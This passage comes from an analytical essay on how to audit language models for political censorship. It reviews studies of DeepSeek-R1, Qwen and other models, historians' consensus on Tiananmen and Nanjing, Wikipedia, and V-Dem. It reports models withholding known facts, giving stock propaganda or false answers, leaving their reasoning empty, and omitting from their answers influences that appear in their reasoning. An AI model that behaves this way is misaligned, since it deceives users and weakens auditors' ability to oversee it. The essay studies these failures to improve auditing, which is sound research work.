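The zero in the baseline row is weaker evidence than it looks, because if R1 produced Type 2 answers 11.1% of the time on every subject, a set of 20 prompts would still contain none about 9% of the time. The keyword scores are more convincing, since they were significantly higher for baseline topics than for sensitive ones. But the baseline changes both the subject and the country, so it can't separate the effect of a political subject from the effect of a connection to China. The 37 topics in the sensitive set about technology, science, the environment and rural issues in China are a better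 comparison, and R1 showed neither type of censorship on them.

The keyword count also limits what a Type 2 case can show. A model that restates the question in its reasoning will use the keywords even if it knows nothing else about the topic. A score of zero therefore suggests that R1 recognised the subject and then wrote about something else. The reasoning may have contained no information about the subject, and the researchers did not check whether it was accurate.

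To look for subtler omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "government" and "transparency" often appeared in this expected answer but not in R1's actual one. However, the word most often missing meant "review" or "comment", and "objective" and "dimension" were also among the most frequently missing. V3 might use such words if it mistook the reasoning for an essay to assess, so the procedure itself may have caused part of the difference.

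V3 may also leave relevant content out of the expected answer. *R1dacted* tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it refused or gave a stock pro-China reply to 13.4% of them. Where V3 suppresses the same content as R1, the comparison will miss the omission.

### Reasoning that is empty, evasive or hidden

Comparing a model's reasoning with its answers works only if the model writes some reasoning. R1 wrote none in any of the 10,030 censored cases that *R1dacted* collected, and 97.3% of its replies were stock statements rather than refusals. An auditor looking for content that appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its answers would have found none.

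This is hard to reconcile with the other study. Both teams drew on China Digital Times for their sensitive topics, yet in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* R1 wrote on-topic reasoning for all but 12 prompts. *R1dacted* found high censorship rates in the full R1, while the distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output, censored at most 0.3% of the same prompts. Testing distilled models therefore doesn't explain why *R1dacted* found more censorship, although *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* suggests that it does. Language is also an unlikely explanation, because R1 still censored 99.6% of the prompts after translation into Chinese. The form of the questions or the way each team accessed the model may have mattered, but neither study tested this.

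A developer can use very few examples to teach a model to skip its reasoning. *R1dacted* added 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Adding more of these replies also made it skip its reasoning more often on unrelated science questions. Empty reasoning is therefore a reason to look more closely at an answer, but it doesn't prove that the question was politically sensitive.

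A model's reasoning can also avoid the subject, just as its answer does. About a quarter of the history prompts in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* triggered censorship, yet R1's answers on history stayed close to the ones V3 wrote from R1's reasoning. The researchers suggest that both sets of answers may have drifted away from the question. If so, the auditor has the same problem as with DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers, where the reference was as slanted as the text under test.

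Even a clear gap between a model's reasoning and its answer may have nothing to do with politics. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. Each question included a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor favoured a certain answer or that a leaked answer key gave it. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint to a wrong answer, Young searched its reasoning and answer for words that referred to the hint.

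| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models, and was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures aren't comparable with the 11.1% for Type 2 censorship, because Young counted references to a hint and the other team counted keywords from the question. But they show that models often leave things out of their answers even when no government has an interest in the subject. An auditor needs to know how much a model usually leaves out before treating an omission as political.

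Young distinguishes filtering, where a model deliberately omits something, from reformulating, where it writes a tidy answer that leaves out how it got there. Many of the answers were a single letter, so they had no room for anything else. In a few cases, the model explicitly planned in its reasoning not to mention something, which is much better evidence of filtering.

Young also cautions that reasoning is a second piece of generated text, not a direct record of the model's computation. In the 11.8% of cases with no mention of the hint anywhere, the hint had apparently still changed the answer. Political training could also change an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. The test covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini process their models' reasoning to varying degrees before showing it, so an auditor of those models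 may be comparing the answer with an edited text.

### Taking the politics out of a question

When a model refuses outright and shows no reasoning, the auditor can still change the question. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* to try to separate political refusals from caution about harm. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed under its own policies or at governments' request. The other half came from a public collection of prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which a language model adapted to other countries.

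They then had GPT-4o extract the topics of each prompt and insert them into the fixed question "Can you answer questions about …?" They gave both versions to seven models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o also sorted the replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures. The refusal rates below are complete refusals as a share of all replies except failures.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, reworded | Relative fall |
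|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled Llama 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |

Yadav and colleagues first read a fall in refusals after the politics was removed from requests as a sign of political censorship. They reasoned that a model that refuses a request because it is dangerous should still refuse the version without politics, since the danger remains. If the model complies instead, politics must have caused the original refusal.

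This inference is valid only if the rewording removes the politics and keeps the danger, but the fixed question largely keeps the politics and removes the danger. One of the original prompts asks for a plan to help American protesters regroup after the arrest of their leaders. The reworded version would ask only whether the model can answer questions about something like protest planning, which is still a political subject but doesn't require the model to write a plan. The researchers predicted that refusals would fall because removing the politics "removes the harmful content", which is the explanation they needed to rule out.

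Other evidence also suggests that harmful content caused many of the original refusals. *R1dacted* examined what appears to be an earlier version of the collection that supplied half of the prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts in that version, and the researchers judged many of them to be harmful in themselves.

Yadav and colleagues also use a second reading, in which the refusals that remain after rewording count as censorship. The two readings can give opposite results. Suppose a model refuses a share *π* of the original prompts because of their politics and a share *δ* because of their danger. Refusals fall by *π* if rewording removes only the politics. If it removes only the danger, they fall by *δ* and *π* remains. Llama 3.3 70B's refusals fell by 97%, so nearly all of them were political on the first reading and almost none were on the second.

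The second reading fits this rewording better, because the political subject stays in the question. Under that reading, the distilled DeepSeek model would be more censored than GPT-4o or Mixtral, at 11.8% against 7.0%. But a model can comply with the reworded question by replying "yes", which doesn't show that it would give any information about the subject. Since the researchers studied only refusals, an answer that omits the important facts also counts as compliance.

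The 26.7% for Llama 3.1 8B is a share of the few replies that made sense, because the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 87% of the reworded questions. It refused only about 3.5% of all the reworded questions. The paper labels the distilled Llama model "DeepSeek R1", but *R1dacted* found that this model censored only 0.15% of the prompts that the full R1 censored, so its score is weak evidence about R1.

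Yadav and colleagues also kept the original wording of the prompts and tried to remove the political content from two small models' internal representations of them. To avoid removing the harmful content too, they chose what to remove by comparing political prompts with difficult prompts about non-political taboos. Refusals fell from 63% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% for OLMo. This method is closer to what the inference requires, but a separate safety model stopped working altogether after the same treatment, so damage to the models could explain some of the fall.

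### Changing only the country

A more controlled rewording changes only the country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested ten models on the same political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the versions about China. General caution about a type of task would not produce this difference, because the task is the same in each version.

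A second experiment varied whether a request would help people act together and whether it supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether the request involved collective action than on which side it took, and they refused more often even when the request was to organise peaceful support for the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused some criticism that involved no organising.

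One objection is that the same request can be more dangerous in one country than in another. Organising a march is riskier in Shanghai than in Paris, and carries no risk in an invented country. A model could therefore refuse more requests about China because of the risk to users, rather than to protect the Chinese government. The Oversight Board's test gives this explanation some support, since several American models also refused more requests about restrictive governments. The preference for refusing collective action doesn't show which explanation is right, because even a peaceful pro-government march could get its organisers into trouble if the authorities hadn't approved it. Factual questions mostly avoid this problem, because explaining what happened at a protest is much less risky than organising one.

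### Withholding and inaccuracy

At best, these methods show selective withholding, where a model produces content in one setting but leaves it out in another, and does so more often on politically sensitive subjects. They don't show that the fuller version is accurate. In Young's experiment, the content missing from the answers was a hint that pointed to a wrong answer.

A model can also have a good reason to leave something out. Suppose it considers the claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre in its reasoning, rejects it for lack of evidence, and doesn't mention it in the answer. Simply comparing the reasoning with the answer would count this as an omission, although the model only discarded a false claim. The auditor has to read the reasoning to see whether the model dropped the claim because it was false or because it was sensitive, and the model's stated reason may not be the real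 one.

Restoring the missing content also does not guarantee balance. If a model's reasoning about Resolution 2758 contains only the arguments of Beijing's critics, and its answer contains no arguments, the answer has withheld something. But the reasoning would still be a poor reference, because it leaves out Beijing's position.

An auditor needs facts from outside the model to call an answer false. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models that often gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and Tiananmen but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. The correct answers suggest that the models had the knowledge but usually withheld it. Letting the models reason before answering did not significantly change their honesty.

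Casademunt and colleagues could see that the answers were inconsistent without any outside reference, but they needed one to decide which answers were correct. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each of 90 questions 20 times, extracted the facts that appeared in at least three of its answers, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts, which they used as the truth. Their measure of falsehood therefore depends on two American models, although their evidence of withholding comes partly from Qwen's own behaviour.

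*InfoOps Bench* (2026) also relies on an outside judgement of the facts. It tests whether models refuse political content because the content is harmful or because it concerns China, using 50 claims that are critical of China but, in the researchers' judgement, factually grounded. For ten of the 19 models, the compliance rate was less than 10 percentage points lower for these claims than for harmless ones. The researchers conclude that political censorship partly explains the low scores of two Chinese developers. Most of the evidence for the claims is strong, but one claim calls Taiwan "a de facto independent nation", and a model could object to that label while accepting who governs the island.

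Finally, neither the reasoning nor a reworded question can reveal a fact that censorship kept out of the training text. A model whose training text never mentioned an event will omit it from both its reasoning and its answer, so it will look more open than a model that mentions the event in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer.

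## Historical scholarship as the reference

An auditor who wants facts about past events from a source other than a model can turn to historians, who cite documents that other people can check. Few auditors can redo the archival work on dozens of events, so they rely on what historians agree about. But historians may agree because of political pressure, as Soviet historians often did, so the auditor needs a way to tell when agreement is evidence.

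### When agreement indicates knowledge

In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues that an outsider can take a consensus as a sign of knowledge if knowledge explains the agreement better than the alternatives do. People may also agree because they fear punishment, depend on the same funder or share a prejudice. In an earlier article, *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), Tucker calls this sign plausible but fallible, since people can agree on a falsehood or know something without agreeing.

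Tucker sets three conditions, and each one weakens a rival explanation:

- The consensus is uncoerced, so fear doesn't explain it.
- It is "uniquely heterogeneous". The people who agree have no common interest, allegiance or bias that would account for their view, and no equally mixed group agrees on a contrary view.
- The group is large enough that its agreement is unlikely to be an accident.

*Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* (Tucker, 2008) discusses the consensus among historians that the Holocaust happened. Jewish and Gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing historians all share this view, and no single bias runs through that group. The deniers are Nazis or Nazi sympathisers, so their politics explains their view well enough. Dissent therefore doesn't cancel a consensus if the dissenters share a trait that explains why they disagree.

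Historians' method is also a reason to expect knowledge from them in particular. Tucker argues that they have shared this method, associated with the German historian Leopold von Ranke, since the early nineteenth century. They look for similarities between surviving documents or other traces, and infer the past event that best explains them. If a soldier's diary, a burial ledger and a foreign diplomat's letter describe the same killings, and none of the writers copied another, the most likely explanation is that the killings happened.

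Historians agree on only part of what they write. In Tucker's example, two historians of the New Deal, the American economic programme of the 1930s, can agree on what happened, its causes and its effects, while one praises a more humane state and the other regrets the loss of self-reliance. On this view, an auditor can use what historians agree on as a reference and should attribute the judgements to the historians who make them. The reviewer of Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that anyone can separate knowledge from interpretation so cleanly. The doubt is reasonable for a word like "massacre", because a historian who uses it both reports killings and condemns them.

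### Objections to the three conditions

Coercion is the easiest of these causes to recognise, but experts can also present a false consensus without being threatened. *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller 2013) cites a 1956 report by American geneticists on atomic radiation. The geneticists disagreed seriously about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared losing authority to physicists and partly because they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Tucker can reply that they shared a professional interest and so fail the second condition. He also warns, in a passage quoted in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey 2025), that political threats, money and class interests have corrupted academic institutions, with German universities under the Nazis as the extreme case. He therefore asks for a group that is mixed, not just accredited.

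The second condition has drawn the most criticism. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that people with different biases can arrive at the same unfounded view by accident. Tucker restates her claim in terms of probability. Let *C* be the consensus, *K* shared knowledge, and *B*₁ to *B*ₙ the biases of *n* subgroups. Solomon would then need

P(*C* | *B*₁) × P(*C* | *B*₂) × … × P(*C* | *B*ₙ) > P(*C* | *K*).

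The product on the left shrinks quickly. If each of five subgroups has a 50% chance of being led to the view by its own bias, all five will hold it about 3% of the time. Tucker concludes that accidental agreement is a poor explanation.

Miller answers that biases often point the same way. If each of five subgroups has a 90% chance of reaching a given answer, all five agree on it 59% of the time. For about thirty years, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper seemed to have refuted the rival bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had more to gain from a chronic disease than from one that a single course of antibiotics could cure. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all favored the wrong answer.

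Miller also objects that the formula describes complete agreement, which is rare even among experts who know the answer. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97% of the time. Tucker had argued that Solomon's historical cases weren't true consensuses because a few scientists dissented in each. That reply is harder to sustain after his 2004 book, which allows for a consensus despite dissenters who share an obvious bias. Tucker has since maintained that, other things being equal, a single shared cause still makes consensus more likely than many separate causes do. That may be right on average, but an auditor has to judge particular cases, and this principle gave the wrong answer in the ulcer case.

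The number of people who agree matters only if they have judged the question independently. Miller discusses a test from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, under which one person's agreement with another adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers fail this test because they agree with the guru either way. Tucker gives the example, which Godfrey also quotes, of a group of four: a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Tucker thinks hundreds of people in different places and institutions are usually enough. When only a handful of experts work on a question, they may well know the answer, but their agreement proves little, so an outsider has to follow their reasoning.

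Miller would replace Tucker's conditions with three others. The parties must mean the same thing by their terms, different kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion, and the group must be socially diverse. He defends the diversity condition by imagining a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study that all turn out to have tobacco funding. Miller's version is useful to an auditor mainly because it requires examining the evidence as well as who agrees. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes Jacob Stegenga's opposing view that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can substitute for social diversity.

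### Closed archives and punished historians

Censorship weakens all three of Tucker's conditions. Tucker describes how the official Soviet history of the revolution changed from purge to purge, and how the people who affirmed each version were either orthodox communists or compelled to agree. Their agreement was not evidence for any version. A broad consensus on Soviet history formed only as evidence became available to historians of different nationalities and politics.

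When historians in a country can't publish freely on an event, an auditor should count them neither as supporters of the official account nor as silent dissenters. But excluding them may leave mostly foreigners and exiles, a less mixed group than Tucker's second condition requires, and some of them may share a dislike of the government. The auditor can partly compensate by giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Tucker mentions Tomáš Masaryk, a leader of the Czech national movement, who helped expose supposedly ancient Czech poems as forgeries although they flattered his own nation.

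Closed archives cause a different problem, because they limit everyone's evidence at once. Ten history books may give the same figure because they all took it from one leaked document, and by Goldman's test they then count as roughly one source. An auditor therefore has to trace each figure back to the original count. The reference also needs a date, since an archive may open later. Tucker distinguishes historians, who revise their accounts when new evidence appears, from revisionists, who keep theirs whatever the evidence, and an auditor who never updates a reference is behaving more like the revisionists.

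Democracies also punish some statements about history, so a practical test for coercion is to compare historians across legal systems. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for example, while the United States and Britain do not. Historians in all three countries agree that the Holocaust happened, which is evidence that the German historians aren't just agreeing under threat.

### The HistoricalMisinfo benchmark

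In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built HistoricalMisinfo, a test set of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has two short narratives. The "factual" narrative summarises mainstream scholarship, and the "revisionist" narrative summarises a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. For the 1957 Kyshtym nuclear accident, the factual narrative describes an exploding waste tank, contaminated villages and an official cover-up, while in the revisionist narrative Soviet officials say nothing or call it a small industrial accident.

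The researchers chose the events and wrote both narratives themselves, without professional historians. They used scholarly and archival sources, most of them in English or from Western academic literature. They aimed for a range of regions, periods and types of distortion, but 84% of the events come from seven countries: China (100), Russia or the Soviet Union (76), Germany (75), Japan and Guinea (50 each), North Korea (40) and the Philippines (30). They left out Turkey because other cases already represented genocide denial.

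A few of the published examples show why a historian's help would have been useful. One entry dates Guinea's "Cultural Revolution" to 1960 in its title and to 1968 in its factual narrative. Another pairs the fact that Japanese textbooks have played down wartime atrocities with nationalist groups' claim that revised textbooks promote patriotism. That claim is an opinion about what textbooks are for, and someone could hold it without denying the fact.

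Because no historian had validated the references, Ortu and colleagues decided not to label any answer revisionist in an absolute sense. Instead, they count an answer as factual if it is closer to the factual narrative than to the revisionist one. Calling an answer factual in this sense is a weaker claim than calling it true, and a historian who later improves the factual narrative can rerun the comparison.

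The judge models' instructions don't quite match this design. They label the two narratives "GROUND TRUTH" and "DISINFORMATION" but tell the judges to pass or fail each answer on accuracy and completeness, so an answer can fail without resembling the revisionist narrative. In the Kyshtym example, the prompt asked for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming it, and the model invented a burst dam. The answer is bad but doesn't repeat Soviet propaganda, and the vague prompt may have caused the error.

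Each event appears in 11 types of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. A second set of prompts pushes the model toward the revisionist version, for instance by asking it to defend a country against false accusations. Three judge models scored the answers of five small or medium-sized models. The table shows the percentage of answers judged non-factual, by majority vote and, for the second set, by two of the judges separately.

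| Model | Neutral prompts, majority | Pushed, majority | Pushed, GPT-5-nano as judge | Pushed, Gemma 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 11% | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12% | 81% | 72% | 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 14% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled Qwen 32B) | 21% | 96% | 96% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 97% | 97% | 85% |

Under neutral prompts, all three judges ranked Mistral last and Grok first. Under pushed prompts, GPT-5-nano rated the two American models the most resistant to revisionism, while Gemma rated them the least resistant. Every judge found a steep rise in revisionism for every model, so that result looks reliable, but the ranking of models under pressure depends on the judge. The rise also doesn't measure suppression, because a model that writes a one-sided speech on request isn't withholding information from a user who wanted it.

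The neutral prompts are more relevant to an auditor. Outright endorsement of the revisionist account was rare, at 0.8% to 4.2% of the non-factual scores, depending on the model. Softening or omitting the worst facts was much more common, at 54.5% of those scores for GPT-4.1 mini. However, some of the highest non-factual rates came from 280-character social media posts and museum labels of about 80 words, which are too short to include most facts. The non-factual group also includes answers that the judges scored as mostly factual with small flaws, about a quarter of the scores for Qwen3.

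Differences between countries are hard to interpret. The non-factual rate was 38% for Guinea, 18% for China, 16% for Japan, 12% for Russia and 11% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do better on events with extensive documentation and strong international agreement. If so, Guinea's rate reflects gaps in the models' knowledge more than politics. Iran has the highest rate, 53%, but that figure is based on a single event.

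The researchers tested the judges against five graduate students in language technology, who rated 30 answers. The judges' majority matched the students' majority 86% of the time. This shows that the judges apply the references roughly as non-historians would, but not whether the references are right. The benchmark also doesn't compare languages, so it can't yet show whether a model gives Japanese and Chinese readers different accounts of Nanjing.

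The instructions allow judges to fail an answer for giving fewer casualties than the factual narrative, but not for giving more. This rule makes sense against deniers, who nearly always minimise, but it would cause problems for both examples below. It passes an answer that doubles a death toll and may fail one that cites a careful low estimate. If the reference gives a range, judges can penalise errors in both directions.

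### Deaths in Beijing in June 1989

The Chinese government gave a death toll for the killings around Tiananmen Square on 30 June 1989, when Chen Xitong, the mayor of Beijing, told the national legislature's standing committee that more than 200 civilians had died, including 36 university students, along with several dozen soldiers and police. He had a strong motive to keep the civilian figure low, so it is a credible minimum but a poor estimate of the total.

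The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' relatives, have collected the names of 202 people who died. The list is strong evidence about each person on it, but the total is a minimum because the relatives worked under police surveillance and couldn't reach every family.

Estimates of the total are higher. Nicholas Kristof, then the *New York Times* correspondent in Beijing, estimated in June 1989 that 400 to 800 civilians had died. In *Quelling the People* (1992), the historian Timothy Brook gathered partial hospital counts that came to at least 478 dead. He also took seriously a figure of 2,600 attributed to the Chinese Red Cross, although the organisation disowned it. In a summary dated 22 June 1989, the US State Department called that figure, which included soldiers, a not unreasonable estimate and judged that civilian deaths had probably not reached 3,000.

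The highest well-known death toll comes from the British ambassador, Alan Donald, who cabled London on 5 June that at least 10,000 civilians had died. The cable became public in 2017 and drew wide press coverage. But Donald was passing on what someone had heard from a member of China's State Council, and he later lowered his estimate to around 3,000. Even when a document was secret and not written for the public, its figures may not come from a count.

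Tucker's third condition fails here, since only a few people have tried to establish the total and several of them relied on the same Red Cross figure. An auditor can't simply cite a consensus, and has to give the evidence with the number. A reference answer might read:

> Several hundred to about 3,000 civilians died in Beijing on 3–4 June 1989 and in the following days. Soldiers shot most of them on the roads leading to Tiananmen Square, not in the square. The government acknowledged just over 200 civilian deaths. Relatives have identified 202 victims, and partial hospital counts came to at least 478 dead. Higher estimates rest largely on a Red Cross figure that the organisation disowned. The government has not opened its records, so nobody outside it can make a full count.

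The auditor could score answers against a range of 400 to 3,000 civilian deaths. An answer of 200 would then be 200 too low, and an answer of 10,000 would be 7,000 too high. If the range started at the 202 named dead, the government's figure would be almost exactly on the boundary, and an answer that repeated it could pass. The names establish that at least 202 people died, but that doesn't make 202 a reasonable estimate of the total.

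The location of the deaths matters as well as the number. An answer that few people died "in Tiananmen Square" may be close to the evidence about the square but still mislead readers about the killings elsewhere in Beijing that night. An auditor should ask about deaths in Beijing as a whole and count an answer that discusses only the square as an omission.

### The joint report on Nanjing

The Nanjing Massacre began in December 1937, when Japanese troops captured Nanjing, then China's capital. In 2006 the Chinese and Japanese governments set up a joint committee of historians, ten from each country, and it published its report in January 2010. The two sides wrote separate papers on the same periods. Both sides described mass killings of prisoners and civilians, rape, and looting by Japanese troops.

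This agreement passes the most important part of Tucker's test, because the two groups had opposed national loyalties and the Japanese historians were accepting a charge against their own country. Twenty government-appointed scholars are a small group, but many historians elsewhere agree with them. An auditor can therefore write one answer on whether the massacre happened and treat a denial as false.

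The two sides disagreed on the number of dead. The Chinese paper used the Nanjing war crimes tribunal's figure of more than 300,000. The Japanese paper noted that figure and the Tokyo tribunal's figure of more than 200,000. It also reported that Japanese researchers' estimates ran up to 200,000, including estimates of 40,000 and 20,000. It attributed the differences to how researchers define unlawful killing, which area and period they cover, and how they assess burial records and population statistics.

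Some of the disagreement is about which deaths to count. A historian who includes the surrounding rural counties will get a higher total than one who stops at the city walls, and both totals can be correct for the area they cover. Miller's first condition is meant to identify this kind of disagreement. The two sides agreed that a massacre took place but not on which deaths were part of it. A reference answer for the toll should specify the area, the period and how captured soldiers are counted before it gives any number.

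In *Historiographic Opinion*, Tucker argues that when uncoerced historians of different backgrounds disagree, the best explanation is that nobody knows the answer. That explanation fits the Japanese estimates fairly well but the Chinese figure less well, because 300,000 is the number on the state memorial in Nanjing, and a historian in China who publicly argued for a much lower one would take a considerable risk. At China's request, the committee also left its papers on the period after 1945 unpublished. The auditor should attribute the Chinese figure to the tribunal that produced it, and shouldn't count Chinese historians who repeat it as independent confirmation.

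Suppose a model answers "more than 300,000" in Chinese and "estimates run from 20,000 to 200,000" in Japanese. Both answers use figures from the joint report, so an auditor who checked only whether each number has scholarly support would pass both, even though each leaves out the other country's figure. A reference containing only the Chinese number would make the Japanese answer look like minimisation, and one containing only the Japanese range would make the Chinese answer look like exaggeration. Only a reference that gives both figures, each attributed to its country, would lead the auditor to record the same omission in both languages.

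### Wikipedia as a stand-in

Auditors who lack the time to read historians often use Wikipedia, which summarises scholarship, cites its sources and exists in most of the languages they test. Its volunteer editors also aim for consensus. According to the site's policy, quoted in Miller's 2013 article, consensus "seems to offer the best method" of ensuring neutrality and verifiability. But the volunteers are agreeing on wording, and their consensus has the authority of historians only where they have chosen and summarised their sources well.

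Wikipedia's language editions have separate editors and differ even in their article titles. The Japanese article on the killings in Nanjing is titled *Nankin jiken*, "the Nanjing Incident", while the Chinese title means "the Nanjing Massacre". An auditor who used each edition as the reference for its own language would accept each country's vocabulary as the standard and could find no suppression in either language.

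A small group can also take control of a Wikipedia edition. An outside assessment of the Croatian edition, published by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021, concluded that a group of like-minded administrators had controlled it for about a decade and had slanted its articles towards Croatian nationalism, including those on the country's fascist regime in the Second World War. Although the English edition has more editors, Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) that a few committed editors had distorted its articles on the Holocaust in Poland.

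The Chinese edition of Wikipedia does not clearly meet Tucker's first two conditions. China blocks Wikipedia, so readers on the mainland need special software to reach it, and many of the edition's editors live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or further abroad. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users and removed the powers of twelve administrators, citing threats to the safety of other editors. Because of where its editors live, the edition is also a doubtful reference on Taiwan's status, as is traditional Chinese text in general.

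Wikipedia is also a poor independent check on a language model, because developers use it as training text. A model that agrees with an article may have memorised it, including its errors. Wikipedia is more useful for finding sources. An auditor can compare the editions in the languages of the dispute, note which facts appear in all of them, and check the works cited for the rest. Agreement between editions is stronger evidence when each cites different scholarship, since editors often translate articles from one edition into another. Articles also change from day to day, so an auditor who scores answers against one should record the exact version.

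## Cross-national expert consensus as the reference

Historians need time to find documents and agree on what they show, so their work helps less with questions about the present, such as how far a government censors its press. For these questions, an auditor could survey experts in many countries and use the answer most of them accept. The best existing model for such a panel is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in which about 4,200 experts rate political institutions around the world. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator independently.

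### Choosing and counting the experts

V-Dem's experts are usually academics or professionals with specialist knowledge, and about two-thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate, according to V-Dem's *Organization Management v16*. That share matters because nationals and foreigners can rate the same country differently. In *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, Bush and Platas (2024) asked Ugandan and foreign experts to rate Uganda using questions from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries out of 100. The Ugandans scored their country about 11 points higher, which put their average well inside "partly free", while the foreigners' average was on the border between "not free" and "partly free".

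In V-Dem's data, Bush and Platas found that nationals were more favourable than foreigners on 43 of 71 indicators, more critical on 14, and no different on the other 14. They don't claim to know which group was right. They also had to decide who counted as an expert, and after their own survey they dropped 31 respondents who could not name the speaker of Uganda's parliament.

The auditor must then decide how much each country counts. Suppose experts in three countries say whether a government ordered a massacre:

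| Country | Experts | Share who say yes | Share of the three countries' population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| B | 20 | 40% | 60% |
| C | 10 | 30% | 30% |

If each expert gets one vote, 78% say yes. The share falls to 53% if each country has equal weight, and to 42% if countries are weighted by population. If consensus requires two-thirds, only the first method produces it, mainly because country A has so many experts. Population weights would give India and China great influence over a worldwide panel.

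The share of experts who must agree also matters, as it does for a panel of models. Requiring most experts in every country to agree stops the countries with the most experts from outvoting the rest, but it also lets any government that controls its own experts keep a fact out of the reference answers. Tucker's conditions for trusting a consensus don't specify what percentage must agree.

### How V-Dem adjusts for strict and lenient experts

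Experts can agree on the facts and still give different scores. Suppose two experts rate a country's press freedom from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). The government has closed one newspaper, but dozens of independent ones still publish. The first gives a 2 because she thinks any closure rules out a 3. The second gives a 3 because most newspapers still publish.

Both then read a vignette, a short description of an invented country, in which the government has closed half of the independent newspapers.

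| | Vignette | Real country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Second expert | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Both experts rate the real country one point above the invented country in the vignette, so they agree about the real country, but one rates more strictly. If both had given the vignette a 1, their different scores for the real country would show that they disagree about it.

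V-Dem's statistical model doesn't simply subtract scores. It assumes that each country has an underlying level *z*, and that each expert has personal thresholds *τ* between one score and the next. The probability that an expert gives a score of *k* or lower is

Φ(*τ*ₖ − *βz*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *β* is the expert's reliability. Take a country with *z* = 1 and two experts with *β* = 1. If the threshold between 2 and 3 is 1.5 for the strict expert and 0.5 for the lenient one, the strict expert has a 69% chance of giving a 2 or lower, and the lenient one 31%. An expert with a *β* near zero gives scores that hardly depend on the country, so the model gives them little weight. V-Dem estimates the thresholds partly from vignettes and partly from experts who rate several countries.

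Vignettes can also reveal disagreements that don't show in the raw scores. Bush and Platas asked their experts how free an election was if a voter could back a party that campaigned openly against the government. On a scale from 0 to 4, the foreign experts gave it 3.3 on average and the Ugandans 2.5. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of Uganda's electoral process. If the Ugandans apply a stricter standard and still give the same score, they probably think better of Uganda's elections than the foreign experts do.

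V-Dem publishes a best estimate for each country and year with a range around it, which usually widens when the experts disagree. An auditor could ask a language model to rate a country on the same scale and check whether its answer falls within the range. The auditor should record which release supplied the range, because scores change between releases as experts join, leave or revise old ratings (V-Dem, *Download the data*, 2026).

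A reader can't trace a V-Dem score back to documents the way they can trace a historian's claim. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that V-Dem's experts don't record the factual basis for their scores. She proposes that language models draft background notes with references for the experts to verify. That could make the scores easier to check, but it would also make them a less independent reference for auditing language models.

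### The dispute over coder bias

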